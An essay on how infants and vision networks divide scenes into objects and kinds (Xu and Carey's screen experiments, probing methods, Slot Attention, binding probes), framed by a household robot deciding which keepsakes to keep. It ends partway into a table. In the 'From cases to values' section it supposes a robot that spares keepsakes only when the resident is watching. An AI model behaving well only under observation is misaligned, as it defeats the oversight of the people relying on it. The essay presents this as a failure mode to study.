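# How Neural Networks Divide the World into Objects and Kinds, and What This Means for the Generalization of Values

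## What it means to divide the world into objects and kinds

People see separate objects, although the eye receives only a field of light. They judge where one object ends and the next begins, track objects as they move and change, and group them into kinds such as dogs, cups and letters. Developmental psychologists study how infants come to do this, and philosophers ask how far these divisions are fixed by the world itself. Neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, also sort what they take in, mostly without being told how. Researchers therefore test whether a network's divisions match human ones. The match matters for anything people want a network to respect, because applying a rule like "do not harm people" to a new case requires some notion of who counts as a person and what counts as harm.

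### Three questions about a letter

Suppose a household robot has one standing instruction, which is never to throw away the resident's keepsakes. She keeps a letter from her late brother in the envelope it came in, and today it lies on the kitchen table among bills and leaflets. The robot has to clear the table.

The robot has to work out how many things are lying there. *Infants' Metaphysics* (Xu and Carey, 1996) calls this individuation, "telling where one ends and another begins". If the robot treats the letter and envelope as one item and classifies it as an opened envelope, it recycles the letter. If it treats them as two items and saves only letters, it throws away the envelope, with the brother's handwriting and the postmark on it. Physics does not settle how many items there are. *Capturing the Objects of Vision with Neural Networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) repeats a rough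 test for what an object is, "grab some and pull": whatever comes with the hand is the object. The letter comes along when the envelope is pulled, but slides out alone when the letter is pulled. The paper also distinguishes things, which the brain picks out one by one, from stuff, which it represents only in summary, as a texture or a material. A robot that registers the tabletop as papery clutter has not picked out any item for the instruction to protect.

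Counting also depends on what one is counting. Frege's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals* retells, is a pack of cards: one deck, or fifty-two cards. (A sortal is a concept that says what counts as one of something and when it is still the same one.)

The robot also has to judge whether an item is the same one that was here yesterday. Yesterday the resident held up the letter and told the robot that it was a keepsake. Today the robot finds a folded sheet with a coffee stain across it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) separates two senses of "the same". Things are qualitatively identical when they exactly resemble each other, and numerically identical when they are one thing and not two. The stained sheet is numerically identical with yesterday's letter, even though its appearance has changed. A good photocopy in the drawer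 looks like the letter did yesterday but is another sheet. A robot that judges by appearance will protect the copy and throw out the original. For many instructions this distinction would hardly matter, since someone who asks for a clean glass will take any clean glass. But it matters for keepsakes. If the robot breaks the cup the resident's mother drank from, an exact replacement will not be the cup she used.

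Numerical identity also raises the question of which changes a thing survives. The encyclopedia's example is a cup that loses its handle. Most people would say that the cup is still there, though philosophers disagree about how to describe what has happened. But if the robot shredded the resident's letter and kept every strip, she would still say that it had destroyed the letter.

The final question is kind membership, which here means whether the item is a keepsake at all. A kind is a group of things that someone treats as the same sort. Some kinds, which philosophers call natural kinds, may reflect how the world is, regardless of who does the grouping. Keepsakes are harder to recognize because what makes something a keepsake is its history and a person's attachment to it, and neither is visible. Suppose a bus ticket from 1974 lies under the letter. The resident bought it on the day she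 met her husband, but she never mentioned it, and it looks like any other old ticket. A robot could individuate the ticket correctly and track it without error for a year, but it would still throw the ticket away if it classified it as litter.

### Telling apart is not yet counting

Individuation requires more than the ability to respond differently to different things, though the two are easily confused. A robot's camera may register a white rectangle with a stamp on it and, a moment later, a cream sheet covered in handwriting. The robot can detect that difference without counting two items. It may have registered one item whose appearance changed, as a playing card's does when someone turns it over.

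Xu and Carey make this point about infants. Suppose a toy rabbit goes behind a screen, a ball comes out, and the infant is surprised. The infant may have inferred that there are two toys, or it may only have expected the rabbit to stay rabbit-shaped and been surprised that one object turned into another. A test of individuation has to show how many objects the infant expects to find when the screen comes down. *Infants' Individuation of Faces by Gender* (Pickron and Cheries, 2019) allows for a similar possibility, that an infant could easily tell two faces apart but take them for changing expressions of one individual.

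Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer (2020) argue in *Why Not Just Features?* that every perceptible difference in number comes with some difference in features such as shape, colour or edges. A video camera, for example, records a different pattern when two ducks are present than when one is, yet it stores only patches of colour and represents no ducks. So in many tests, a system that tracks only features could behave just like one that counts objects. This does not prove that infants or networks work this way, but a researcher who claims that they individuate objects has to find a case in which the two kinds of system would behave differently.

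### Concepts, extensions and boundaries

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept, for both people and machines, as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different instances or contexts. "A dog" and "the colour red" qualify. A unit inside a network might also qualify even if no human language has a word for it, since the definition does not require that people can name or understand the concept.

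The extension of a concept is everything it applies to, including things the learner has never encountered. The resident's concept of a keepsake applies to the bus ticket whether or not the robot has ever seen it. A concept boundary separates what a particular learner counts as an instance of the concept from what it doesn't. The boundary can be blurry, because a learner can treat some items as doubtful cases.

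Let $K$ be the set of things in the house that the resident considers keepsakes, and $\hat{K}$ the set that the robot treats as keepsakes. Items in $\hat{K}$ but not in $K$ are junk that the robot hoards, which is a nuisance. Items in $K$ but not in $\hat{K}$ are keepsakes it is prepared to throw away, and only these break the instruction. Suppose the house holds 1,000 small items and the resident has labelled 20 of them. There are $2^{980}$ ways to sort the rest into keepsakes and non-keepsakes, all consistent with her labels. The labels alone do not determine which of these the robot settles on, which depends on what items it treats as similar.

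### The minimum about networks

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from a target, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this millions of times or more. Barez and colleagues write that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn.

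The target can come from people, as when someone labels each photograph "letter" or "cup". In self-supervised learning, it comes from the data. The program might hide part of a picture and score the network on how well it fills the gap, or show it two crops of one photograph and reward similar outputs for both. No one names the objects in the pictures, so if the network ends up with something like an object or a kind, it comes from the structure of the images and the design of the training.

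Many vision networks begin by cutting the image into a grid of small squares called patches. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches gives 196 of them. The grid doesn't depend on what the image shows, so one patch may contain a corner of the envelope, a strip of the letter and some table, and the whole envelope may span thirty patches. Any grouping of those thirty patches has to happen later, inside the network.

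At each stage of the calculation, the network has a list of numbers, called a representation, for each patch or for the whole image. Just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of graph paper, 768 numbers specify a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where distance and direction still make sense. Representations of letters may lie close together and farther from those of cups. A concept in a network may then correspond to a direction or a region in this space, and its boundary to a surface in the space.

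### What a probe can show

To learn what a representation contains, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes the representation as its input. The network itself stays as it was. In the simplest case the probe computes

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b),$$

where $h$ is the representation, $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. One could collect the robot's representations of several hundred household items, have the resident label each item, and train a probe to predict her labels. If it does well on items that it did not train on, information that predicts keepsakes is present in the representation, and in a form that a simple calculation can read out.

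A successful probe doesn't show that the robot uses that information. The part of the network that decides what goes in the bin may respond only to whether an item is paper and whether it is creased. Barez and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later stages. The probe may have learned to detect something that is only correlated with the property. For example, if the resident keeps most of her keepsakes on one shelf, the probe may have learned to recognise the shelf. And a sufficiently elaborate probe can do so much of the computation itself that its success is weak evidence about the network. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) argues from experiments on synthetic tasks that networks can encode a property without relying on it for the task they perform. A poor score is also ambiguous, because the information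 may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

One partial remedy is a control task, in which researchers give the inputs random labels and train the same probe on them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If a probe scores 90 per cent on the resident's labels and 85 per cent on random ones, most of its success reflects its own capacity to memorise.

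To find out whether the network uses the information, someone has to intervene. In amnesic probing, the researcher takes the direction $w$ along which the probe reads the property and removes that component from the representation:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

The network then continues its computation from $\tilde{h}$. If the robot now bins keepsakes it used to spare, the network was using the information, provided the edit did not damage anything else. If the robot's behaviour stays the same, the result is less clear, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. A different intervention, activation patching, copies the relevant component from one input's representation into another's. The researcher might copy it from the representation of the letter into that of a leaflet and see whether the robot spares the leaflet.

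### What surprise can show

Infants cannot report what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look. In the older technique, habituation, an infant sees one display repeatedly until its interest drops, and then sees a new one. If the infant looks longer at the new display, this shows that it can tell the two apart. The violation-of-expectation method relies instead on infants' tendency to keep looking at events that conflict with what they expected.

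*The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) traces the method to an experiment that Baillargeon and others published in 1985. Infants of five and a half months first watched a screen swing through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box in its path. In one test event, the screen hid the box and stopped against it after 120 degrees. In the other, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as though no box were there. The infants had already tired of the full swing, so if only novelty mattered, they would look longer at the shorter one. If infants look longer at the full swing, the natural explanation is that they thought the hidden box was still there.

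Margoni and colleagues hold that a difference in looking time is never enough by itself, because the natural explanation for it can be wrong. Infants might look longer at the screen's full swing just because they like large movements, so the experimenters also run the events with the box out of the screen's way. The difference should then disappear if it came from an expectation about the box, but not if it came from a liking for large movements. An infant who shows no surprise may still have the expectation, because the event may have gone too fast or the infant may be tired. Infants can also be surprised by a possible event if they hold a mistaken rule about it, so the test measures what an infant expects, whether or not the expectation is true. Paulus (2022) thinks even this view is too generous to the method and argues that researchers should stop using it.

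The kind of violation also matters. In a change violation, an object comes out from behind a screen with a different colour or shape. An individuation violation ends with fewer objects than the event presented, and only this kind tests whether the observer keeps track of how many objects there are.

Researchers can measure surprise in a video model by having it predict what comes next and calculating how far the prediction is from what then happens, either in the pixels or in the model's representations. They show the model two clips that are as alike as possible, except that something impossible happens in one, and check which gives the larger error. A network does not tire, so they can test it on thousands of clips. The results are still hard to interpret. Margoni and colleagues note that a system may have acquired meaningful physical rules or only "more superficial expectations", and Hildebrandt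 and colleagues point out that a program can predict the next frame of a video without representing any objects. Experiments on networks therefore need controls as much as experiments on infants do.

### From cases to values

Generalization is what a learner does with cases unlike the ones it learned from. For the robot, those cases are the 980 items the resident never labelled and anything that arrives in the post tomorrow.

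Value generalization is how a value learned from some cases applies to cases unlike them. It can fail in two ways that look the same to an observer. The robot may have a poor boundary for "keepsake" that excludes the bus ticket, so it throws the ticket away even though it is disposed to spare keepsakes. Or its boundary may be accurate but its value too narrow. If every correction in training came while the resident was in the room, the robot may have learned to spare keepsakes only when she is watching. It then classifies the ticket correctly but throws it away once she has gone to bed. More labelled examples of keepsakes might fix the first problem but not the second.

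## How infants tell one object from two

The robot clearing the table has to work out how many things are on it, and infants face the same problem without words to help them. Psychologists disagree about how infants solve it, and especially about whether a baby who has no concept of a duck or a ball can still tell that there are two things behind a screen. Researchers have since used the experiments from this dispute to test artificial systems that predict video.

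### Sortals and the crushed car

Xu and Carey take the notion of a sortal from philosophy. A sortal is a concept, such as "car" or "animal", that determines what counts as one thing and whether it is still the same thing later. A pack of cards is one pack but 52 cards, and a caterpillar that turns into a butterfly is still the same animal but no longer the same caterpillar. Xu and Carey also use an example from the philosopher Eli Hirsch, in which a junk car goes into a crusher. The process is continuous in space and time, yet at some point people say that the car has gone and that a lump of metal and plastic has taken its place. An observer who followed only the path would not notice that the car had ceased to exist.

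Xu and Carey propose that adults have sortals at two levels. The general sortal is "bounded physical object", and its criteria concern only place and motion. One object cannot be in two places at once, two objects cannot fill the same place, and an object gets from one place to another along a connected path. Specific sortals such as "car" or "dog" add knowledge of how things of that sort can change. A plant that is bigger than the one seen last month may be the same plant, but a bigger chair is a different chair. Many philosophers deny that "object" is a sortal, but Xu and Carey claim only that it works as one in people's thinking.

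One reason to expect the general sortal to come first is that an infant must be able to follow one hand while its shape changes before learning that a hand can change its shape and a cup can't. The infant could follow the hand by its path.

### Spelke's principles and the hidden rod

The best-known account of this general notion comes from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who proposed in 1990 that infants divide a scene by four principles. Cohesion means that surfaces that stay connected as they move belong to one object, and boundedness means that surfaces with a gap between them belong to different objects. Rigidity means that objects keep their size and shape as they move, and no action at a distance means that they affect each other's motion only by touching. Two further principles are continuity, which means that an object moves along a connected path, and solidity, which means that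 two objects cannot be in the same place at once. None of the six concerns an object's colour or what it is for.

Philip Kellman and Spelke had already tested part of this in 1983, with a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. Four-month-olds watched the two visible ends slide back and forth together until they lost interest. They then saw either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the pieces, as though they had taken the ends for parts of one rod. When the rod had stood still behind the block, they showed no preference, even though its ends lined up and matched in colour. The infants seem to have relied on the motion rather than the alignment, which an adult would have used.

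### The duck and the ball

In 1986, Spelke and Kestenbaum tested infants with objects that went completely out of sight, and Xu and Carey later repeated the experiment with 24 ten-month-olds. Two screens stood on a small stage with a gap between them. For 12 of the infants, a toy came out at the far left and went back behind the left screen, and then an identical toy came out at the far right and went back behind the right screen. Nothing crossed the gap. When the experimenter turned the screens aside, these infants looked for an average of 9.3 seconds at one toy and 7.5 seconds at two, which suggests that they expected two even though the toys looked alike. The other 12 infants saw a single toy travel from one side to the other, crossing the gap in full view, and they looked longer at two toys.

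In the second experiment, the cue that there were two objects was a difference in appearance instead of a broken path. The experiment used one wide screen and 48 ten-month-olds in three groups of 16. In the main group, a yellow rubber duck came out on one side and went back, then a white foam ball came out on the other side and went back, and this was repeated several times. Each infant also saw a red truck alternate with a blue elephant. The two toys in a pair were never in view together. An adult concludes that at least two things are behind the screen. A second group saw the same events, except that the experimenter first brought both toys out at once for about three seconds. The third group saw only the outcomes, one toy or two.

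That baseline group is essential, because infants simply enjoy looking at a duck and a ball more than at a duck. With nothing to lead them to expect either number, they looked for 11.7 seconds at two toys and 8.3 at one. An infant who expects two toys therefore has a reason to look longer at one, which is surprising, and also a reason to look longer at two, which are more interesting. To succeed, infants need not look longer at the single toy. They need only show less preference for two than the baseline predicts. If $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the mean looking times at one and two objects, the shift is

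$$s = (t_2 - t_1)_{\text{baseline}} - (t_2 - t_1)_{\text{test}},$$

and a value near zero means that the events behind the screen made no difference to what the infants expected. The table gives the looking times, in seconds, that Xu and Carey report, with the shift calculated from them.

| Infants and what they saw | Baseline, one / two | Test, one / two | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months, identical toys, nothing crosses the gap | 3.8 / 4.7 | 9.3 / 7.5 | 2.7 |
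| 10 months, duck and ball, truck and elephant, never together | 8.3 / 11.7 | 7.3 / 10.3 | 0.4 |
| 10 months, the same toys, first shown together | 8.3 / 11.7 | 6.7 / 6.8 | 3.3 |
| 10 months, familiar things, long exposure, never together | 6.8 / 8.9 | 5.6 / 7.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 months, familiar things, long exposure, shown together | 7.2 / 9.7 | 7.7 / 7.0 | 3.2 |
| 10 months, familiar things, short exposure, never together | 6.6 / 9.1 | 6.9 / 10.7 | −1.3 |
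| 12 months, familiar things, short exposure, never together | 8.1 / 11.5 | 8.7 / 7.7 | 4.4 |

The contrast also appears in individual infants. In the group that never saw the duck and ball together, 15 of 16 infants looked longer at two toys, compared with 5 of 16 in the group that had. Later summaries sometimes misreport this result. For example, *Social Engagement Leads Infants to Represent People as Individuals* (Woo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Xu and Carey's ten-month-olds as having looked equally long at both outcomes. They actually looked longer at two toys, while the successful group looked equally long at both outcomes.

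Xu and Carey checked whether the infants had noticed the difference between a duck and a ball by leaving each toy standing in view during the event. Infants who saw a duck every time lost interest, while those who saw a duck and a ball in turn did not, so they had noticed the difference. They still showed no sign of expecting two objects. Using objects that parents rated as very familiar (a bottle, a ball, a cup and a book) and letting the infants look until they lost interest didn't help either. Infants who had seen the objects side by side took about as many trials to lose interest as infants who hadn't, so there is no sign that one group had learned more about what the objects looked like. Only the infants who had seen them side by side expected two.

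At twelve months infants succeeded without that help. Twelve of the 16 preferred two objects at baseline, but only four did after the test events. Some ten-month-olds may have succeeded too. Parents of 23 of them filled in a questionnaire about which of the four nouns their child understood. The 10 infants reported to understand at least two looked equally long at both outcomes, while the 13 reported to understand one or none still preferred two objects. The sample is small, the measure is a parent's guess, and knowing the words could be either a cause or an effect of succeeding at the task.

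Xu and Carey called the idea behind these experiments the object-first hypothesis. It holds that infants have the sortal "object", with its criteria of place and path, before they have "duck" or "ball". On this view, a ten-month-old registers that an object came out on the left and that an object came out on the right, but doesn't decide whether they were the same object. Similarly, an adult who passes a leaf on the pavement in the morning and a leaf in roughly the same place on the way back will usually not decide whether it was the same one.

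Studies of reaching support the same conclusion. In *Bases for Object Individuation in Infancy* (2000), Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor let ten- to twelve-month-olds reach into a box they could not see into, and measured whether the infants kept searching for a toy that should still have been inside. In a similar study that Xu and Carey mention, twelve-month-olds reached in about twice after seeing a duck and a ball come out in turn, and about once after seeing a single toy come out twice.

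Twelve-month-olds might succeed with a bottle and a ball because the two differ in shape, not because they are different kinds. To test this, Xu, Carey and Quint (2004), in *The emergence of kind-based object individuation in infancy*, gave infants of that age objects that differed in their properties. Lin, Stavans and colleagues (2024) report in *Infants Can Use Temporary or Scant Categorical Information to Individuate Objects* that those infants failed when both objects were balls (a small soccer ball and a large red glittery one) or both were cups (with different sizes, patterns and handles), although an adult would easily notice the differences.

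### Earlier successes with shape and size

Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, questioned Xu and Carey's interpretation of the ten-month-olds' failure. In the standard task, an infant watches objects go behind a screen and must then compare that event with a second one that has no screen. The infant may count the objects correctly but fail at the comparison. Wilcox and Baillargeon devised simpler tasks that took place within a single event, and Wilcox (1999), in *Object individuation*, reported that infants as young as four and a half months could use features to individuate objects. They used shape at that age, pattern from about seven and a half months and colour from about eleven and a half. Infants use size at least as early as shape.

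Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In one of Wilcox's tasks, a large ball goes behind a screen and a small ball comes out on the other side, and the screen is too narrow to hide both. Infants look longer at this than at the same event with a wide screen. They may have inferred that there are two balls and realised that both could not fit. But they may instead have thought that one ball had shrunk, which would surprise them even if they had not counted the balls. Lin and colleagues, including Baillargeon, now classify this result as detecting a change. FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replication studies, records one attempt to repeat the 1998 work, by Krøjgaard and colleagues in 2013. FORRT classes the outcome as mixed, with no indication that infants had used the difference between the objects.

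Better evidence comes from tasks in which one of the two objects stays in sight. In experiments that Lin and colleagues review, a block slid behind a screen, a ball came out on the other side and stopped in full view, and the experimenter lowered the screen to show nothing behind it. Infants aged five and a half to nine months looked longer at this than when a ball went behind the screen and a ball came out. In another version, the screen was a cloth fringe within reach, and infants reached for the fringe more than for the ball. An infant who thought the block had turned into the ball would have no reason to search behind the screen.

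Infants of nine and a half months even succeed with a ball and a block in a task close to the standard one, but only if the lowered screen reveals a transparent panel with the toy behind it. Brain recordings suggest similar ages. A region at the front of the temporal lobe, which earlier work had linked to individuation, became more active in infants of five to seven and a half months when a ball alternated with a block, but not when a green ball alternated with a red one. At eleven and a half months, it became more active in both cases. This interpretation assumes that the region responds to the number of objects rather than to any change of shape or colour that an infant notices.

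So infants under a year can use appearance to tell two objects apart when the event is still going on, or when only one object remains hidden. We still need to explain why they fail when both are out of sight and the scene changes.

### What a spoken label does

Xu (2002), in *The role of language in acquiring object kind concepts in infancy*, found that words can help infants tell two objects apart three months earlier than they otherwise would. When the experimenter said "Look, a duck!" or "Look, a ball!" as each toy came out, nine-month-olds expected two toys. They did not expect two when both toys were called "toy". Two different tones or emotional expressions didn't help either, so the benefit does not come just from hearing a different sound with each toy. Xu suggested that words serve as "essence placeholders", meaning that an infant who hears a new word infers that the object belongs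 to a kind whose members share some underlying property, even if the infant doesn't yet know what that property is.

*Do Early Nouns Refer to Kinds or Distinct Shapes?* supports this. Ten-month-olds who heard two different labels for a pair of objects expected the objects to make different sounds, and those who heard one label twice expected the same sound. If the infants had thought the words named only shapes, they would have had no reason to expect anything about the sounds.

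Cues other than labels also help. Ten-month-olds succeed if someone greets them and shows them that one object plays a tune and the other flashes. Even four-month-olds succeed after watching one tool squash sponges and another pick them up. Xu's account can accommodate these results, since what a tool does is a good sign of its kind. Infants need no help with some pairs. Nine- and ten-month-olds tell a doll from a toy dog, and a ball that moves by itself from an identical ball that a hand carries.

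Results like these have led researchers to revise the object-first hypothesis. Croteau, Cheries and Xu (2024), in *The development of kind concepts*, argue that by their first birthday infants have at least three broad sortals, for objects, animate things and agents, and that language and demonstration then help them build narrower ones such as "cup". In this revised account, infants still acquire general sortals before specific ones, but "object" is not the only sortal they have before "duck" and "ball".

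### Two counts that have to agree

One result fits badly with the comparison to the leaf on the pavement. If an infant is unsure whether there is one thing behind the screen or two, it should at least be surprised to find nothing. But twelve-month-olds who saw two red cups with different patterns come out one at a time showed no surprise when the screen was lowered and the stage was empty. They were surprised by the empty stage when the same cup had appeared on both sides. In another experiment, nine-month-olds saw a toy wolf and a ball lifted in turn from a box, and were not surprised when the experimenter shook the box and it made no sound. If the experimenter took one of the toys away first, they expected the other to rattle.

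In 2019, Maayan Stavans, Baillargeon and others proposed that the infant's mind has two systems. The object-file system opens a temporary record of what and where each object is, and distinguishes records only by category: human or not, in front or behind, and from about twelve months also ball or cup. The physical-reasoning system works out what should happen in an event, such as one thing hiding another. It uses those categories and any features the infant has learned are relevant to that kind of event.

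With two balls of different colours, the object-file system therefore counts one object and the physical-reasoning system counts two. During the event, the physical-reasoning system's count guides what the infant expects, which is why infants do well with the transparent panel. When the event ends, the infant can store it in memory only if the two systems' counts match. If one ball is outside the screen, the object-file system can use the difference in location to open a second record, which makes the counts match. If both balls are hidden, it can't open a second record, so the infant doesn't store the event and has no expectations about what happens next.

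The two-system model and Xu's account both give categories a central role, but for different reasons. For Xu, kinds matter because an object cannot change its kind, so objects of different kinds must be different objects. In the two-system model, a category is only a tag that keeps two records apart, so any contrasting category should work, even a trivial or short-lived one.

Lin and colleagues tested this with 96 fourteen-month-olds and two cylinders that differed only in colour and pattern. In one introductory event, a hand placed one of the cylinders on a base, and in another it placed a base on top of the other cylinder. The cylinders then came out in turn from behind a screen, which dropped to reveal only one. Infants looked at it for 24.2 seconds, compared with 14.8 seconds when only one cylinder had appeared. In control groups, where the cylinders had the same role or had not touched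 the base, the times were 18.4 and 21.5 seconds. The cylinders' different positions in the introductory events were enough for infants to expect two, even though position does not define a kind, since the same cylinder can be underneath at one time and on top at another.

In Lin and colleagues' other experiment, nine-month-olds saw a row of three shoes and a row of three cups, or three blocks and three cylinders, and then the middle object from each row was used in the standard task. The infants expected two objects, unless the experimenters had swapped the middle objects between the rows. Xu and Carey had argued in 2000 that such rows could produce only shallow perceptual categories, so this result counts against their view. But it is less secure than the result with the bases, because Lin and colleagues left out 29 infants who looked for the full 40 seconds allowed, and long looking is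 the reaction the experiment was meant to measure. The experiment with fourteen-month-olds had the same limit, but no infants were excluded for reaching it. The excluded nine-month-olds were split fairly evenly between the experimental and control conditions, so leaving them out is less likely to have created the effect.

Neither explanation easily accounts for a 2025 finding by Woo and colleagues. They showed infants of seven to ten months videos of two people who came out in turn from behind a panel, smiled and said "Hello there!" The people in each pair were of the same race and gender, so it is hard to say what difference in category infants could have used to tell them apart. Infants nevertheless looked longer, relative to baseline, when only one person remained, whether or not one of the two was their own caregiver. In a follow-up with 47 infants, this happened with friendly people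 but not with people who looked away and spoke flatly. However, the difference between those two conditions was not statistically reliable, so the experiment doesn't establish that friendliness matters. The baseline trials also complicate the result, because they had already shown every infant the two people side by side. Seeing both objects at once was what let Xu and Carey's ten-month-olds succeed with a duck and a ball.

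### Could it all be features?

Hildebrandt and colleagues think that every side in this dispute has assumed too much. Stavans and colleagues had sorted the experiments into six types, and Hildebrandt and colleagues point out that the physical-reasoning system alone gives the right number of objects for five of them, while the object-file system alone gets three wrong. In the sixth type, the standard task with two objects of the same category, infants form no expectation, and neither system alone predicts this. Hildebrandt and colleagues conclude that object files are unnecessary and that infants could manage with expectations about patterns of features. This seems possible in principle, since neural networks and a robot with a camera have reproduced some of infants' looking behaviour without anything like an object file.

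They explain the failures by the patterns an infant has seen. An infant who sees a small blue ball and a big red ball together expects to see blue beside red again when the screen falls. An infant who sees them one after the other has two patterns that do not match and no experience of how such a sequence ends, so it expects nothing in particular. This explanation fits Xu and Carey's second experiment well, including the success of the infants who had seen both toys at once.

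This explanation fits the experiment with two screens less well. No infant there had seen two ducks come out together, so there was no such pattern to repeat. Hildebrandt and colleagues answer that the edges of the screens distinguish a scene with two screens from a scene with one. But the infants who watched a toy cross the gap also saw two screens, and they reacted the opposite way. The groups differed in whether anything had appeared in the gap. An infant might have learned from experience that when things turn up on both sides of an empty gap, there will be two of them. That rule would apply to things whatever they look like, and it is not clear how having it would differ from having the general notion of an object.

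One control group in Lin and colleagues' experiment with the bases also poses a problem for the features view. Each cylinder had its own distinctive base, but both cylinders had been on top of their bases or both underneath. These infants failed, though they should have succeeded if any difference in the accompanying pattern were enough. Each cell in this comparison had only about 12 infants, so the result is only suggestive. Memory experiments also provide evidence against the features view. Kibbe and Leslie (2019) hid a doll and a ball in two places, and later revealed either the first one hidden or something else in its place. Six-month-olds remembered whether the hidden thing was humanlike but forgot what it looked like. A defender of the features view can reply that "humanlike" is itself a pattern of features. But Hildebrandt and colleagues define features so broadly, including categories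 and movements, that this kind of reply is always available, which makes the view hard to test. The two-system model, by contrast, led to the prediction that standing under a base would help, which could easily have turned out false.

Defenders of object files compare them to pins on a map, one for each of a company's trucks. The critics have a stronger objection here, which is that the person placing the pins must already know which truck is which, so the comparison assumes the ability that object files are supposed to explain. Object files may still describe what infants do once they can tell one object from another, but they do not explain how an infant first divides what it sees into separate objects that can be counted.

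Hildebrandt and colleagues also suggest a better test. A child plays with several toy fire engines that look exactly alike, only one of which has a working siren. The child then has to put them away, either in a plain box that mixes them up or in a box with compartments. A child who chooses the compartments cares which engine is which, and the engines' appearance can't be the reason. The robot faces the same problem with the resident's letter and its photocopy. Ten-month-olds could not do the test as it stands, so a result from older children would not settle what the babies in front of the screen were counting.

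## How vision models group the parts of an image into objects

The infants in these experiments could follow a toy along its path before knowing what kind of toy it was. A network processing a photograph has no movement to use, but it still has to represent that thirty of the image's patches belong to the envelope and the next dozen to a leaflet. Researchers use the term object binding for representing several features or image regions as belonging to one object.

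### A red square and a blue circle

*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) illustrates the problem with two pictures. One contains a red square and a blue circle, the other a blue square and a red circle. A network that stored only which features were present would represent both pictures the same way, because each contains red, blue, a square and a circle.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, calculated how much such a record leaves out. Each of their images contains 18 objects, which they chose from the 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes. Let $O$ be the list of combinations present in an image and $F$ the list of colours and shapes present. $O$ determines $F$, but $F$ does not determine $O$. The binding information in a representation $Z$ is

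$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z),$$

where $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about $O$, in bits, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Z$ is known. In their test images $H(O)$ is 39.9 bits. A perfect list of colours and shapes would supply only 7.0 of them, and the other 32.9 concern which colour goes with which shape.

People also sometimes match features to the wrong objects. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) summarizes the psychologist Anne Treisman's theory that a person attends to one place at a time and combines the features found there. Without that step, someone shown a red circle and a blue square may see a blue circle and a red square.

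### Building objects in

One solution is to build grouping into the network. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) gives a network a small set of slots, each a list of numbers that can describe one object. The paper compares slots to the object files described in research on infants, because all slots share one format and any slot can hold any object.

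The slots start with random values. For each image location $i$ and slot $j$, the network computes a score $M_{ij}$ for how well the features at that location match the slot's current contents. It then turns the scores into shares:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{il}}}.$$

The sum runs over the $K$ slots, so the shares of each location add up to one. If a location on the envelope scores 2 with one slot and 0 with the only other slot, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12. Ordinary attention divides by a sum over locations instead, which allows every slot to take the same conspicuous region. Each slot then averages the features at all locations, weighted by its shares, and a small learned network combines this average with the slot's old contents. A slot that happened to get slightly more of the envelope now matches the envelope better, so it gets a larger share in the next round.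 Locatello and colleagues used three rounds.

The network can learn this without labelled objects. A decoder turns each slot separately into a partial picture with a mask, the network combines the partial pictures, and training reduces the difference between the result and the original image. A slot can hold only limited information, so the reconstruction is more accurate when each slot takes a region that a short description can capture. In computer-generated scenes of plain solids, those regions are the objects. On one set of such scenes, the network's grouping scored 98.8 on a measure where 100 is perfect agreement with the true objects and 0 is chance. A version with an ordinary network in place of Slot Attention scored 60.4.

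Photographs are harder because one object can have several colours, like a striped shirt, and two objects can share a colour, like a grey cat on a grey sofa. According to *QASA* (2026), a later system called DINOSAUR therefore has the slots rebuild the output of a pretrained vision network instead of the pixels. In *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) find that slot methods are still too sensitive to low-level features. People also choose the number of slots, which limits how many objects a network can represent separately. A network with seven slots could represent Frege's pack of cards as one deck but not as fifty-two cards.

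### Binding without slots

Most vision models have no slots. In a vision transformer, each patch's representation takes in information from the other patches at every layer, but nothing in the design forces the model to group patches of the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues tested whether models learn this grouping anyway in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025). They trained probes to predict, from the representations $x$ and $y$ of two patches, whether the patches lie on the same object.

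The simplest probe scores each patch by itself and adds the scores, $s(x,y) = Wx + Wy + b$. This is a poor way to detect sameness. Suppose that all patches of the letter have one representation and all patches of a cup have another. The score for a letter patch and a cup patch is then exactly halfway between the score for two letter patches and the score for two cup patches, so it can never be lower than both. A probe for sameness has to compare the patches, and the one that worked best multiplies them:

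$$P(\text{same}) = \sigma\left(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b\right).$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ each reduce a patch's representation to a shorter list of numbers, the product measures how well the two lists match, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues call this a quadratic probe.

Li and colleagues used ADE20K, a collection of photographs with outlines around the objects. Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. A single threshold on the distance between the two patches' representations is right 77.16% of the time. The table gives each model's best accuracy and, calculated from their figures, the share of the 72.6% baseline's errors that the probe removes.

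| Model | Training task | Accuracy | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
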